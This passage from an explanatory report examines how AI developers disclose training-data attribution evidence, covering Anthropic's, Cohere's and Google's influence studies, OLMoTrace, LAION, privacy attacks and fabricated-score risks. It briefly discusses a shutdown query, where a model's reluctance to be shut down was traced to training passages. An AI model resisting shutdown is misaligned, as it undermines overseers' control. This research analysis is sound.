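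Grosse and colleagues also usually left out high-scoring passages whose influence came almost entirely from one or two tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. Their rule takes the square root of the sum of the squared token influences, divides it by the sum of their absolute values, and excludes any passage with a ratio above 2/3. A passage whose influence is split equally between two tokens has a ratio of 0.71 and is excluded, while one split equally among three has a ratio of 0.58 and is kept. The researchers say they do not know whether the excluded passages reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. They do not report how many they excluded for the shutdown query.

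The crowdworkers' summaries show some of what this rule can hide. For a query about completing a computer program, the top two passages after filtering have scores of 0.018 and 0.016 in the largest model, but the summaries include a passage that scored 0.027. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the passage printed for the smallest model is a textbook explanation with a score of 0.122. The summaries list six passages with higher scores, including a page of headlines from Pakistan and an article comparing central bankers' mistakes to an LSD trip. The textbook passage was therefore, at best, the highest-ranked one left after filtering, and it makes the smallest model's influences look more sensible than its raw scores do.

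Another summary describes a passage about German politics that scored 9.924 for a query about a babysitter's wages. If that score were right, adding one copy of the passage to the corpus would make the smallest model about 20,000 times more likely to give the answer. This is hard to believe, and readers can spot the problem only because the researchers published the score with the summary.

Other omissions are harder to assess. The researchers chose to look only at passages that made a completion more likely, so the paper shows none with a negative influence. They also averaged some results over 50 randomly selected queries but listed only 29, so they evidently ran others that readers cannot see.

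The researchers compared their estimates with the result of further training that gave one passage extra weight and penalised large changes to the model's parameters and predictions. The estimates matched fairly well, but the researchers left open how closely this procedure resembles ordinary training. They did not test causation by retraining a model without the passages. They used the passages to argue that the refusal came from imitation and not from sophisticated planning, but called this weak evidence because a planning ability might draw on so many examples that none would rank highly.

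### What the printed text gives away

The passage about Hal also mentions the characters Chandra, Curnow and Floyd and the spaceship Discovery. It appears to come from *2010: Odyssey Two*, Arthur C. Clarke's 1982 novel, which is still in copyright. The paper does not name the book, but many science-fiction readers would recognise it, and anyone else could search for the characters' names. Clarke's estate could infer from one printed page that at least part of the novel was probably in Anthropic's corpus.

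Readers cannot tell from the page how it entered the training corpus. Anthropic's copy could have come from a licensed e-book, a pirated scan or a website that quoted the scene. A document identifier would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. The researchers left it out, so they disclosed that they had the text but withheld information about where it came from.

The top passage from the word-overlap search, which appears in the paper's opening figure but not among the ten in the table, raises a different problem. It reads as a personal account of chronic illness, in which the writer's body, brain and bowels argue with the writer's depression and anxiety through a day of severe pain. The writer also wonders about no longer breathing. The paper does not name the writer, but it reproduces several hundred words of distinctive prose. If the original is still online, anyone who searches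 for a sentence from it might find the page and its author.

The paper also reproduces comment threads from online forums without removing the usernames. In one thread, retrieved for a query about making paperclips, someone asks for advice about choosing between two partners and discusses their sexual history with one of them. The writer's username appears only as "deleted", which suggests they had closed the account, but the text remained in the corpus and is now also in the paper.

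A researcher who prints passages in full should expect some readers to identify the people who wrote them, even if the law allows the printing. A later section covers the legal rules on quotation and personal data.

### Excerpts, redaction and paraphrase

Developers who want to show their evidence without printing whole passages can publish short excerpts, remove identifying details or describe the passages, but each option makes some checks harder.

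| Form of disclosure | Can readers judge relevance? | Could someone with the model recalculate the score? | Could a web search find the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Short excerpt | Only for the part shown | No | Usually |
| Redacted text | Mostly | No | Often, if whole sentences remain |
| Paraphrase | Only if they trust the summary | No | Seldom |

A short excerpt reproduces less of a protected work than the full passage, but it provides little privacy, because a single unusual sentence can be enough to find the source. Excerpting also lets the developer choose the most persuasive lines. The line "I am afraid" from the chatbot script in the table could look like strong evidence on its own, but in the full passage it is something a user might say to the chatbot, whose own replies include "I have no fear." For the shutdown query, Grosse and colleagues cropped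 the passages in their opening figure but avoided this problem by printing the top ten for each model in full in an appendix.

Redaction works best for details that are irrelevant to the claim. Readers would have lost almost nothing if the usernames had been removed. Removing the characters' names from the Hal scene would have been less effective, because the remaining sentences would still identify the novel. In the account of illness, the wording itself could identify the writer, so a useful redaction would have to remove most of the passage. Changing any of the text also changes the document gradient, so an outsider with the model could not use the redacted version to check the original score.

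Paraphrasing gives the best protection, but it makes readers depend on the paraphraser. In one query, for example, an assistant rejects a proposed deal between its helpfulness and harmlessness modules. Grosse and colleagues describe the largest model's top passage for this query as about how to design the objectives of an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent. A crowdworker describes the same passage as a comparison between how AI handles new information and how a cleaning robot reacts to unfamiliar things. The printed text is an introduction to AI safety that uses a cleaning robot as its main example. Both descriptions are defensible, but the first makes the passage sound much closer to the query.

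The crowdworkers' relevance judgments should also be treated with some caution. The workers were told that the passages might have influenced a chatbot and asked to explain how each one related to the query, which encouraged them to look for connections, although they could answer that a passage was irrelevant. One worker suggested that an article about photographers' use of light might relate to a question about firing a bullet because both involve "shots". Mixing in random training passages, without identifying them to the workers, would have shown how often people find a connection by chance.

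An outsider also can't safely score a paraphrase in place of the original, even with access to the model. Grosse and colleagues took a passage of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations and put each translation first instead. The passage's influence on an English-to-Mandarin query fell from 0.116 to 0.030, although its content was the same. A faithful paraphrase that reorders the ideas could have a similar effect.

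Developers can treat each passage differently. For the shutdown query, Anthropic could have named Clarke's novel and quoted a few lines, paraphrased the account of illness, removed the usernames, and printed the other passages in full. It could also have given a score for every passage, including those its filter excluded. Readers would have lost the exact wording of two passages, but they could have seen how much each passage mattered and what the filter had removed.

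## Cohere's 2024 reasoning study: queries, selected documents and score statistics

A November 2024 study by Ruis and colleagues, from the AI company Cohere, makes claims about whole rankings of 5 million documents. These rankings are far too long to print, unlike the particular passages that Anthropic's 2023 study made claims about. Ruis and colleagues released the questions, a selection of documents and many statistics calculated from the influence scores, but not the scores themselves.

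### The question and the design

When a language model works out (7 − 4) × 7, it might retrieve 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21 from training documents that contain those calculations, or it might apply a procedure learned from many worked examples. Ruis and colleagues reasoned that influence scores could help distinguish these cases. Documents containing the answers should score highly if the model retrieves them, whereas if it applies a procedure, many questions of the same type should be influenced by a shared set of documents, even when the numbers differ.

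The study covered two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, 40 mathematical questions and 20 controls. For the mathematical questions, both models calculated the slope of a line between two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations. The controls resemble the other questions but require no recall or reasoning. For example, one control states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for the slope.

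The researchers built their sample of 5 million documents by taking six sequences of 512 tokens from each training batch. They scored each document for all 100 queries per model, producing 200 rankings. To compare long and short answers, they divided each score by the information in the completion, measured in nats (the negative natural logarithm of its probability). A score of 0.01 means adding the document would raise the completion's log-probability by 0.01 for every nat of information in it.

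The study has five main findings, and the release supports them to very different degrees:

| Finding | What readers have | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Documents have similar influence on questions of the same mathematical type | All the correlations between queries | The analysis of the correlations, but not the correlations themselves |
| Each document matters less for reasoning than for facts | Graphs and averages | Very little |
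| Answers often rank highly for factual questions and almost never for reasoning | Some of the documents that contain answers | That answers appear where claimed, but not that they are absent elsewhere |
| Influential documents often show how to do the calculation | Some of the documents, and a model's labels for the rest | Whether the published documents show a procedure |
| Code and mathematics sources are over-represented for reasoning | Graphs by source | Very little |

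### What the release contains

In their reproducibility statement, the researchers acknowledge that the models and training data are proprietary and list what they provide instead. The most complete item is the set of queries and completions for both models, with the keywords they used to look for answers. For the equation 5x + 21 = 91, the keywords include "91 - 21 = 70" and "70 divided by 5". Readers can see what each model wrote and look for forms of the answer that the keywords would miss.

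According to Ruis and colleagues, the supplement also contains many of the documents with answers that they found in the top 0.02 per cent of the rankings, and one example of each answer to a reasoning step that they found anywhere. It also has documents that show how to calculate a slope. The researchers found 20 of these in the top 100 for the slope questions, seven with the method in code and 13 with it as equations. In a blog post, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues say that the supplement and the online demo include "some" of the 20.

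The demo lists all the queries. Readers can select one, sort its documents by score or rank, and open the full 512 tokens of each. However, the demo contains only about 80 documents for the 200 rankings, so it illustrates the findings but doesn't give readers enough to test them. To protect privacy, the researchers removed a username and a date from one web page in the RefinedWeb dataset. Anthropic had not made such redactions in its forum threads.

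The researchers released the correlation between every pair of queries, 4,950 figures for each model, which is the most useful part of the release for anyone who doubts the interpretation. The paper reports p-values below 4 × 10⁻⁸ for many pairs of questions of the same type, but with 5 million documents a correlation of only 0.0025 would reach that level. The size of the correlations matters much more, and readers can examine it in the released figures. For the larger model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions correlate more strongly than any slope question does with a query of another type. Only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear equations pass the same test, and Ruis and colleagues concluded that superficial similarities could explain most of the linear-equation result.

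Readers can also test whether the correlations reflect similar wording and layout rather than the type of mathematics. Two slope questions whose completions differ only in their numbers have a correlation of 0.89. Another pair, with the same answer and the same steps laid out differently, has a correlation of 0.55. Wording and layout therefore explain part of the effect. Since the completions are public, anyone could measure how similar the wording is in each pair and see how much the type of mathematics adds.

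The statement also lists public weights for the 35-billion-parameter model, but these are of limited use for checking the study's scores because they belong to the final model, which Cohere trained further after the stage used in the study. The researchers calculated document gradients with an earlier base model and query gradients with a fine-tuned version of it, and the statement lists neither as public. An outsider who recalculated a score with the final model would not know how closely it should match the original.

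The study also compares scores from Cohere's code with scores from a public implementation of the same method. The researchers offered this comparison because they could not release the code, which is part of Cohere's internal infrastructure. They used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on a small set of Wikipedia text. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.993, and their top-50 lists shared an average of 46.7 documents. This is good evidence that the internal code implements the method correctly on a small model. The public code cannot handle models above about 1 billion parameters, so nobody could repeat the comparison on the models in the study. Those models also required approximations, which the researchers tested on GPT-2. The approximate scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the full method's scores under the settings used for the 7-billion-parameter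 model, and 0.93 under those used for the larger one.

### Checking that something is present

The finding about procedures is fairly easy to inspect. One highly ranked document is a short JavaScript function that takes two points, calculates (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) and returns the equation of the line. Anyone can see that it contains a method for finding a slope but not the answer to a particular question. Documents of this kind appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's.

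For arithmetic and linear equations, readers have to rely more on labels. The researchers gave each query and its top 500 documents to Command R+, a larger Cohere model, and asked it to choose keywords describing how they were related. They published the prompts and the totals. They also reported that the model applied the label "reasoning traces" to almost every document, including many that did not fit it, and they dropped that label from the results. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but the mislabelling is a reason for caution about the labels they kept. Publishing a random hundred of the labelled pairs would have let readers estimate the error rate.

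### Checking that something is absent

The researchers looked for answers in the top 500 documents for every query, counting a mathematical answer as present if several documents together supplied all the steps. For the smaller model, they found answers to 55 per cent of factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of mathematical ones. For the larger model, they found answers to 30 per cent of factual questions and none of the mathematical ones.

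Ruis and colleagues explain in the blog post that these percentages cover only the questions the model answered correctly. The 7.4 per cent represents two questions, so the smaller model evidently got 27 of its 40 mathematical questions right. If it got 20 of the 40 factual questions right, as the design intended, 55 per cent is 11 questions. They add that each model had one factual question that it got wrong although the answer ranked highly. Counting every question, the smaller model's totals are therefore about 12 of 40 factual questions and at least two of 40 mathematical ones, which is still a large difference.

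A single published document could refute the claim that answers are absent, but no selection of documents can establish it. To check the claim, a sceptic would need all 500 documents for each of the 40 mathematical queries, or 20,000 query-document pairs for each model. Some documents appear for several queries. For example, one page of exercises on the order of operations is in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. But the documents could still total up to 10 million tokens of other people's writing, with the copyright and privacy problems described in the previous section.

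Cohere could have allowed a partial check by publishing only the calculations in the 20,000 texts, which a program could extract. Few people would object to publishing lines such as "5 + 4 = 9", and readers could search the list for each step of each answer. They would miss answers written out in words and would have to trust the extraction, but they would no longer depend entirely on the researchers' keywords and on Command R+.

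The study counts a document as absent if it ranks outside the top 500. The researchers found one such document, containing 5 + 4 = 9, a step in one of the arithmetic questions, at rank 2,140, which is higher than 99.96 per cent of the sample. Two other documents that together contain a full answer rank 896,542 and 4,997,351, which fits the researchers' interpretation much better. Three examples are too few to show which case is typical.

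The study has the least evidence for the larger model. The researchers found seven documents with answers to its reasoning steps, and four of them were in the top 0.02 per cent, though these did not combine into a full answer. That four-in-seven proportion is hard to interpret because they searched the top of each ranking far more thoroughly than the rest.

### An explanation that the release cannot test

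Ruis and colleagues raise another possible explanation of their results. The models might depend on documents so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens contained hardly any of them. In that case the researchers ranked relatively unimportant documents, and answers might rank highly in the full corpus after all.

They consider this unlikely because the documents they did find are clearly relevant, the sample contained answers to many steps but these were not influential, and the pattern mostly disappears for the control questions. It would also be odd for a model to depend on rare documents for sums with small numbers, which are everywhere. These arguments are reasonable, but outsiders cannot test the explanation because they have neither the corpus nor the models used in the study. A complete set of scores would not settle the matter, since it would cover the same sample.

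Cohere could test the rare-document explanation by searching the whole corpus for text that contains the answers to the reasoning steps, which requires no gradients, and then scoring only the matches. Scoring 10,000 documents would take about 1/500 of the computation that the original sample needed. If these documents scored no higher than those already in the sample, the rare-document explanation would be much less plausible.

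### What a billion scores would add

Scoring 5 million documents against each of 200 queries produces a billion scores. At 4 bytes each, they would take up 4 gigabytes, or 20 megabytes per query, and a reader could download them in minutes. The fitted approximation of the Hessian for the larger model contains about 320 billion numbers and would take up about 1.3 terabytes at the same precision.

Other researchers have published attribution results on this scale. *Capabilibara*, a project on the origins of language models' abilities, has released an archive of outputs from attribution runs that took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. Its working set has 5,678,621 documents from Dolma 3, the open corpus behind Olmo 3, and the project also publishes lists showing how it drew the sample. Because the corpus is public, readers can look up the text that a score refers to.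 Cohere could publish its scores without the text, in a table with one row per document and one column per query.

Such a table would also have to include the size of each document's gradient, which would add 40 megabytes for the two models. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by this size and ranked the documents again to reduce noise before looking for answers, so readers would need the sizes to reconstruct the top 500. A one-byte label for the source of each document, such as Wikipedia or StackExchange, would add 5 megabytes and let readers recalculate the finding about code.

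With the table, readers could recompute all the published correlations and check whether they depended on a few extreme documents. They could also try other cut-offs. If the researchers marked the documents in which they had found answers, readers could see how the results changed with a cut-off of 5,000 or 50,000 instead of 500.

Anyone with the scores could also refit the power laws. As in Anthropic's study, the highest scores fall with rank along a nearly straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. For mathematical questions that the larger model answered correctly, the average slope is −0.36, so doubling the rank reduces the score by about 22 per cent. For factual questions it is −0.32. The steeper slope would mean that the top few documents account for a greater share of the influence in reasoning, but the researchers warn that noise might explain it. The steepest curve,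 with a slope of −0.45, is for a question about a line between two points. The top document for that question is a web page about a lunar eclipse seen from a Pacific island in 1946. Refitting without the top document in each ranking would show whether the difference in average slope remained.

Full scores would also reveal some omissions. On a curve with a slope of −0.36, the top document should score about 2.3 times as much as the tenth (10^0.36 ≈ 2.3). If a developer secretly deleted the ten highest-scoring documents, the original eleventh and twentieth would become the new first and tenth, and the ratio between their scores would be only about 1.24. One curve could be this flat at the top by chance, but it is very unlikely that forty would be.

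### Why invented scores could still pass

A dishonest developer could produce a billion plausible scores without running a model. Suppose that the published correlation between two queries is 0.89. The developer draws 5 million random numbers x for the first query and another 5 million, z, from the same bell curve. For the second query it uses

y = 0.89x + 0.456z

where 0.456 is the square root of 1 − 0.89². The correlation between x and y will be 0.89 to about three decimal places. A standard extension of this method can match an entire table of 4,950 correlations. The developer can then stretch the highest values to follow a power law, with a small correction for the effect on the correlations, and assign the documents it has published to suitable ranks. Every statistic would agree with the paper.

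An outsider can therefore use the full scores to check that the statistics are consistent with one another, but checking the computation also requires obtaining at least some of the scores independently. Cohere could score the roughly 80 documents in the demo with the public 35-billion-parameter model and publish the results, the unredacted texts and the fitted approximation. Another laboratory could then repeat the calculation. This would test Cohere's method on a large model, but not the original rankings.

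The public model can't adequately replace the originals without such a comparison, because influence scores can depend heavily on the model. For the 36 questions that both of Cohere's models answered, Ruis and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.02 between the two models' scores for the same documents. The final 35-billion-parameter model is much more closely related to the base model than the smaller one is, but nobody outside Cohere knows how similar its scores would be to the base model's.

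### What influence scores can reveal about people

Scores contain no text, so publishing them doesn't reproduce anyone's work. However, an attacker can still use them to work out whether a particular record was in a private dataset, which is called a membership inference attack. If the dataset consists of patients with a certain illness, learning that someone's record is in it reveals that they have the illness.

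Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, examined a system that explains each prediction by showing the user the most influential training examples. They tested it mainly on logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model than a neural network. An attacker who has someone's record can submit it as a query. A training example often strongly influences the model's prediction for itself, so if the record was in the training data, the system may well return it. If it does, the attacker knows for certain that the record was in the training data, because the system only returns real training examples.

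An attacker can also try to recover records they do not already have. Random queries soon stop revealing new records, because a few peculiar examples, such as mislabelled ones, dominate the explanations. Shokri and colleagues designed an algorithm that looks for queries where the examples already recovered have little influence. It reconstructed almost the entire dataset when each record had many features. Members of minorities were at greater risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

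These attacks require the ability to submit new queries and receive training examples in return. They are a serious concern for any developer that wants to offer a public attribution tool over a private corpus, but they do not apply directly to a fixed table of scores without text.

*DeepLeak* (2026) shows that numerical scores alone can also reveal whether an example was in the training set. It studies explanations that score each feature of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its contribution to the prediction. The attacker trains substitute models on known data, records how the scores differ between examples that were and were not in the training set, and trains a classifier to recognise the difference.

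The experiments closest to a release of influence scores are in *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026). In their setting, an organisation such as a hospital uses a small private set of images to select training data from a large public pool. It scores each public image by its similarity to the private images or its estimated influence on them, and trains only on the highest-scoring public images. The researchers asked whether publishing the scores reveals which private images were used for the selection, even though the model never trains on them.

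The similarity method often revealed which private images had been used. Each public image's score depends only on the private image most like it, so an attacker can work backwards from the score to that image. Even a list of selected images without scores was enough to recover every private image that had affected the selection. The influence method averages over all the private images, which reduced a standard attack to little better than guessing, but a different attack can still succeed. Someone who can calculate each candidate's contribution can treat every public score as an equation and solve for the candidates that were included. With 12.8 million public images and 1,000 candidates, there are far more equations than unknowns. In one test with 1,000 private images, this attack on unprotected influence scores identified all of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the images that the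 organisation had not used.

The private images in this research correspond to the queries in an attribution study, and the public pool corresponds to the corpus, so the lesson for developers is mainly about queries. If a developer traced a behaviour using real users' conversations and published the average influence of each document in a public corpus, the averages might reveal whose conversations it had used. Cohere's queries are about slopes and the capital of Belgium, so it had no private conversations to protect.

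### Rounding, binning and noise

For a study like Cohere's, the greater risk comes from the rows of the table. Each document has 100 scores for each model, which together can identify it. Someone with a copy of a document, the model and the fitted approximation could calculate the document's scores and look for a matching row. A match would be strong evidence that the document was in the sample. A novelist might welcome this way to check whether their book was included, but the developer's lawyers might consider it a leak.

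Rounding the scores would do little to prevent it. If Cohere published only the sign of each score, and only for one model's 40 factual questions, there would still be about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, or some 220,000 for every document in the sample. Scores for different factual questions are almost uncorrelated on average, so most documents would probably have a unique pattern. An attacker who got a few signs wrong could use the other 60 queries to compensate.

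Separating the columns is much more effective. If Cohere sorted each query's scores from highest to lowest and removed the row numbers, nobody could combine one document's scores across queries. Readers could still recalculate the slopes and look for suspicious gaps, but they could not check the correlations. Rounding would then help, because many documents would share the same value. With three significant figures and a slope of −0.36, at most about 14 documents near rank 500 would be tied, which would hardly affect the analysis.

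Binning, or publishing only the number of documents in each score range, hides more. It preserves the general shape of the distribution but loses detail at the top, where there are few documents and readers have the most reason to look.

Adding random noise is the only one of these methods that can provide a formal guarantee, known as differential privacy. It limits how much the presence of one record can change the probability of any published result, by a factor of at most e^ε apart from a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε requires more noise and gives better protection. In the experiments by Wahdany and colleagues, the success rate of the attacks fell as follows, where guessing would achieve 1 per cent:

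| Noise | Similarity scores | Influence scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 100% |
| ε = 100 | 5.4% | 33.2% |
| ε = 10 | 1.1% | 1.7% |

An ε of 10 is a weak theoretical guarantee, since e^10 is about 22,000, but it stopped the attacks the researchers tried. They leave the question of how much it reduces the scores' usefulness to future work.

If a developer added noise to every document's score, the noise would have to be about as large as the top score to hide the most influential document. With a slope of −0.36, the top score is about nine times the 500th, so noise of that size would scramble the whole top 500. Noise does much less damage to the counts in a binned release, because one document changes only one count per query. For 100 queries, an ε of 1 and a one-in-a-million failure probability, each count would need noise of roughly 50 documents, leaving aside the document's effect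 on the model itself. That noise would barely change the count for a range containing 50,000 documents, but it would obscure the count for a range containing only the top 50.

The easiest useful addition to Cohere's release would be the top 500 scores for each query, sorted separately and rounded. These 100,000 numbers would take up less than half a megabyte. Readers could use them to refit every slope and look for missing documents among the highest scores. While the base models remain private, the scores would reveal almost nothing about whose writing was in the corpus.

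## Google's fact-tracing study and the LAION image lists: document identifiers

Readers can't learn what documents say from attribution scores alone. Identifiers can help them find the text without the developer printing it, provided that they can access the documents. Researchers at Google traced a model's answers through C4, a corpus that anyone can download, so readers can look up every passage the researchers cite. LAION, a German non-profit, published the web addresses of billions of images without the images themselves. As the web changes, those addresses can stop leading to the original images.

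### Tracing facts through the whole of C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, consists of English web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies much of the web. It has 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens, and the public version gives each passage's text, web address and crawl time. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4. They scored every passage for every query, whereas Anthropic and Cohere had scored samples of their corpora.

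They could do this because their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores it for reuse. The compressed gradients for the 8-billion-parameter model fill 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage. The researchers rescale every gradient to the same magnitude, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tend to rank highest. They also reduce the weight of what the queries have in common, so that a passage does not score highly just for resembling the question's wording.

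The main queries are 5,415 facts from Wikipedia, written as prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with the correct answer as the completion. Chang and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each of the top ten passages retrieved for a fact states that fact. In a hand check of 200 of these judgements, about one in eight was wrong. They also trained the finished model for one more step on a single one of these passages and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

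| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, which compares meanings | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| TrackStar without its two main corrections | 1.5% | 0.04 points |

BM25, a refinement of the word-overlap search in Anthropic's study, is much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar finds have over 2.5 times as much effect on the model. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, those that the dataset labels as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices. A developer that publishes the most convincing documents may therefore leave out more influential ones.

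Some of the passages TrackStar ranks first make sense on reflection. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after:", the top passage is about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. It doesn't mention Walt Disney, but it could reinforce the model's tendency to answer such prompts with a person whose name resembles the place's. For a prompt about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other top passages look like noise, such as a podcast announcement for a prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded.

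The extra training step directly tests cause and effect, but it measures only the effect a passage would have on a finished model. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training might have little further effect by the end, and Chang and colleagues suspect that this happens with very common facts.

Google's researchers released their prompts, the model's outputs and a web tool for browsing the top passages. The release covers 12,311 queries, made up of the 5,415 facts, 966 of the model's factual errors, 2,238 common-sense questions, 1,492 arithmetic word problems, 2,000 simple sums and 200 generated story summaries. The paper does not mention releasing the trained model, the 87-terabyte index or the full scores. Cohere's full scores would fit on a memory stick, but Google's would take up about 18 terabytes at 4 bytes each.

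### What a reader can do with an identifier

The paper prints passages without their web addresses. But C4 is public, so anyone can search it for a sentence from a passage, find the record, and confirm that the passage is in the corpus. Readers still have to rely on Google's statement that it trained the model on C4.

The record lets a reader see where a passage came from. The top passage for the nationality of Ryan Miller, an ice hockey goalkeeper, starts with hockey, then moves to a drive up a canyon, martial arts equipment and a detective who rarely leaves his house, and includes a link to a shop selling football shirts. It is obviously spam, but a reader would need the address to tell whether it was a comment on a genuine hockey site or part of a site made entirely of such text. People who read C4 can also learn about the corpus as a whole. According to lecture slides from Princeton University,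 its largest single source is Google's patent site, and many of the patents are machine translations or scans of old documents.

A reader can also count copies of a passage. One of the top passages for a question about the French word "Présent", which the model took to be English, repeats the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in" followed by lists of languages. It looks like an automatic message that many websites share. An influence score covers only one copy, so a duplicated document can matter far more than the score measures. On the scale in Anthropic's 2023 study, 40 copies of a page with a seemingly negligible score of 0.05 would together raise the answer's log-probability by 2 if their effects add up, which multiplies its probability by about seven.

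Outsiders can also try a rival method. They can run BM25 over C4 without a model and see which relevant passages TrackStar ranked low. Influence methods require a model, and while Google's is unavailable, outsiders would have to train their own or use a different one. The code is less of an obstacle, because the *Trackstar* guide for Bergson, an open-source attribution library, describes a single command that runs a separate implementation of TrackStar.

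### Editing the data and training again

A researcher who can locate documents in the training data can also change them, which makes a causal check possible. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) did this with Olmo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had released the training data in its original order, along with checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

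Nadkarni and colleagues looked for facts that the model started to answer correctly at one checkpoint and kept answering correctly at the later ones tested. They went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced relevant documents in the training data between the two checkpoints, and repeated that stretch of training. When they replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, the model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if it had always given the most common answer. Learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which meant changing 17 to 44 per cent of the data. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

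Exam questions may not contain a pair of names to search for, so the researchers used BM25 to choose 1,000 documents per question. Replacing these documents reduced the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of science questions from 89.8 to 48.3 per cent. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they instead moved relevant documents to an earlier point in training, and its accuracy on science questions it had not yet learned rose from 11.9 to 59.4 per cent.

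This is compatible with Google's finding that the passages BM25 retrieves have relatively little influence. Nadkarni and colleagues changed a thousand documents per question, while Chang and colleagues measured the effect of one at a time, and documents that each have little effect can have a large effect together.

For others to repeat the experiment, a developer would have to release more than a list of influential documents. The researchers also needed the rest of the training data in order, the checkpoints, and the optimizer state. They needed several runs per condition because repeating the same stretch of training gave different results, which they attribute to how the work is divided among processors. In one condition, the standard deviation between runs was 7.2 percentage points. They edited only short stretches near the start of training, so their results concern when and how the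 model first learned a fact, not whether the finished model would have known it anyway.

### OLMoTrace and exact matches

The Allen Institute also lets the public search its models' training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds phrases in a model's response that also occur word for word in the training data. For the largest model it supports, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, about 29 times as many as C4, and takes 4.5 seconds on average.

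The tool is fast because the institute has sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining entries, so around 40 comparisons are enough to search hundreds of billions of tokens. The tool finds the longest match starting at each point in the response and keeps the matches made up of the rarest words, typically about 23 matches per response. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance using BM25. For most pretraining documents, users can also see the address of the original web page.

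None of this measures influence. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the response, or even as evidence that it is true. If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool shows pages with the same words, but the model might have written the sentence even if any one of those pages had been missing from its training data. Word matching also wouldn't lead the tool to retrieve the page about Gerlaw City for a question about Disneyland.

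Exact matching has other weaknesses. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source of a piece of code first if someone has renamed the variables, because each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many programs share. The tool also joins overlapping matches into one highlighted phrase, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that this phrase may not occur anywhere in the corpus. If one document contains "the ship sailed at dawn" and another contains "at dawn the crew woke", the tool could highlight "the ship sailed at dawn the crew woke" even if no document contains that phrase.

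OLMoTrace, however, offers far more evidence than Anthropic or Cohere did that a phrase was in the training data. Anyone who doubts it can look the phrase up, or download the data and search it independently.

### From a public corpus to a private one

Findings from C4 may not hold for the models that most people use. Chang and colleagues describe C4 as smaller and less curated than the data behind most modern language models, and their model was weak even for its size. It got 9.7 per cent of simple sums right, so the passages that influenced its arithmetic are weak evidence of how a competent model calculates. In better models, there may also be a smaller gap between the passages that state a fact and those that influence the answer. As the Google models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages became more likely to state the fact. Only the large developers can check how far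 that trend continues.

Evidence about an attribution method carries over from one model to another better than evidence about what a particular model learned. A developer could run its private attribution code on a public model and corpus, publish the results, and let others repeat the work. Cohere did this with GPT-2, and Olmo 3 would allow the same test on a much larger model.

A developer could also publish identifiers for the part of its corpus that came from a public crawl. Common Crawl stores its copies of web pages in very large archive files. Digital Corpora's *Types of Common Crawl Data used* explains that retrieving a page requires the archive file's name, the position where the page starts and the page's length. With these three values, readers could retrieve the page as the crawler saved it, even if the website has since changed or gone offline. If the developer also published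 its code for cleaning pages and the scored passage's start and end positions in the cleaned text, readers could reconstruct the exact tokens behind a score.

For the remaining documents it could give a score and a broad label, such as "licensed book" or "written for the developer". In the invented shutdown example from the first section, readers would see a document labelled "written for the developer" with a score of 0.42, ranked above three stories and reviews they could look up. They could not read the top document, but they would know that the strongest influence was not science fiction.

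Readers of such a list would still have to trust the developer that the listed pages were in the training corpus. Common Crawl is so large that a dishonest developer could find a page in it to support almost any claim, and developers discard many of the pages they collect. An identifier lets readers confirm that a page exists and that they are looking at the right one. Showing that the page was in the corpus requires further evidence, such as the hashes and commitments in the next section.

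### LAION's list of addresses

*LAION-5B* (2022) describes a dataset of 5.8 billion records, each containing the web address of an image, its caption, its dimensions and some automatic labels, such as the probability that it has a watermark. LAION took the addresses and captions from Common Crawl, downloaded the images to check that they matched their captions, and published the records without the images. Hong, Hutson and colleagues report in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) that the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen were all trained on parts of the dataset.

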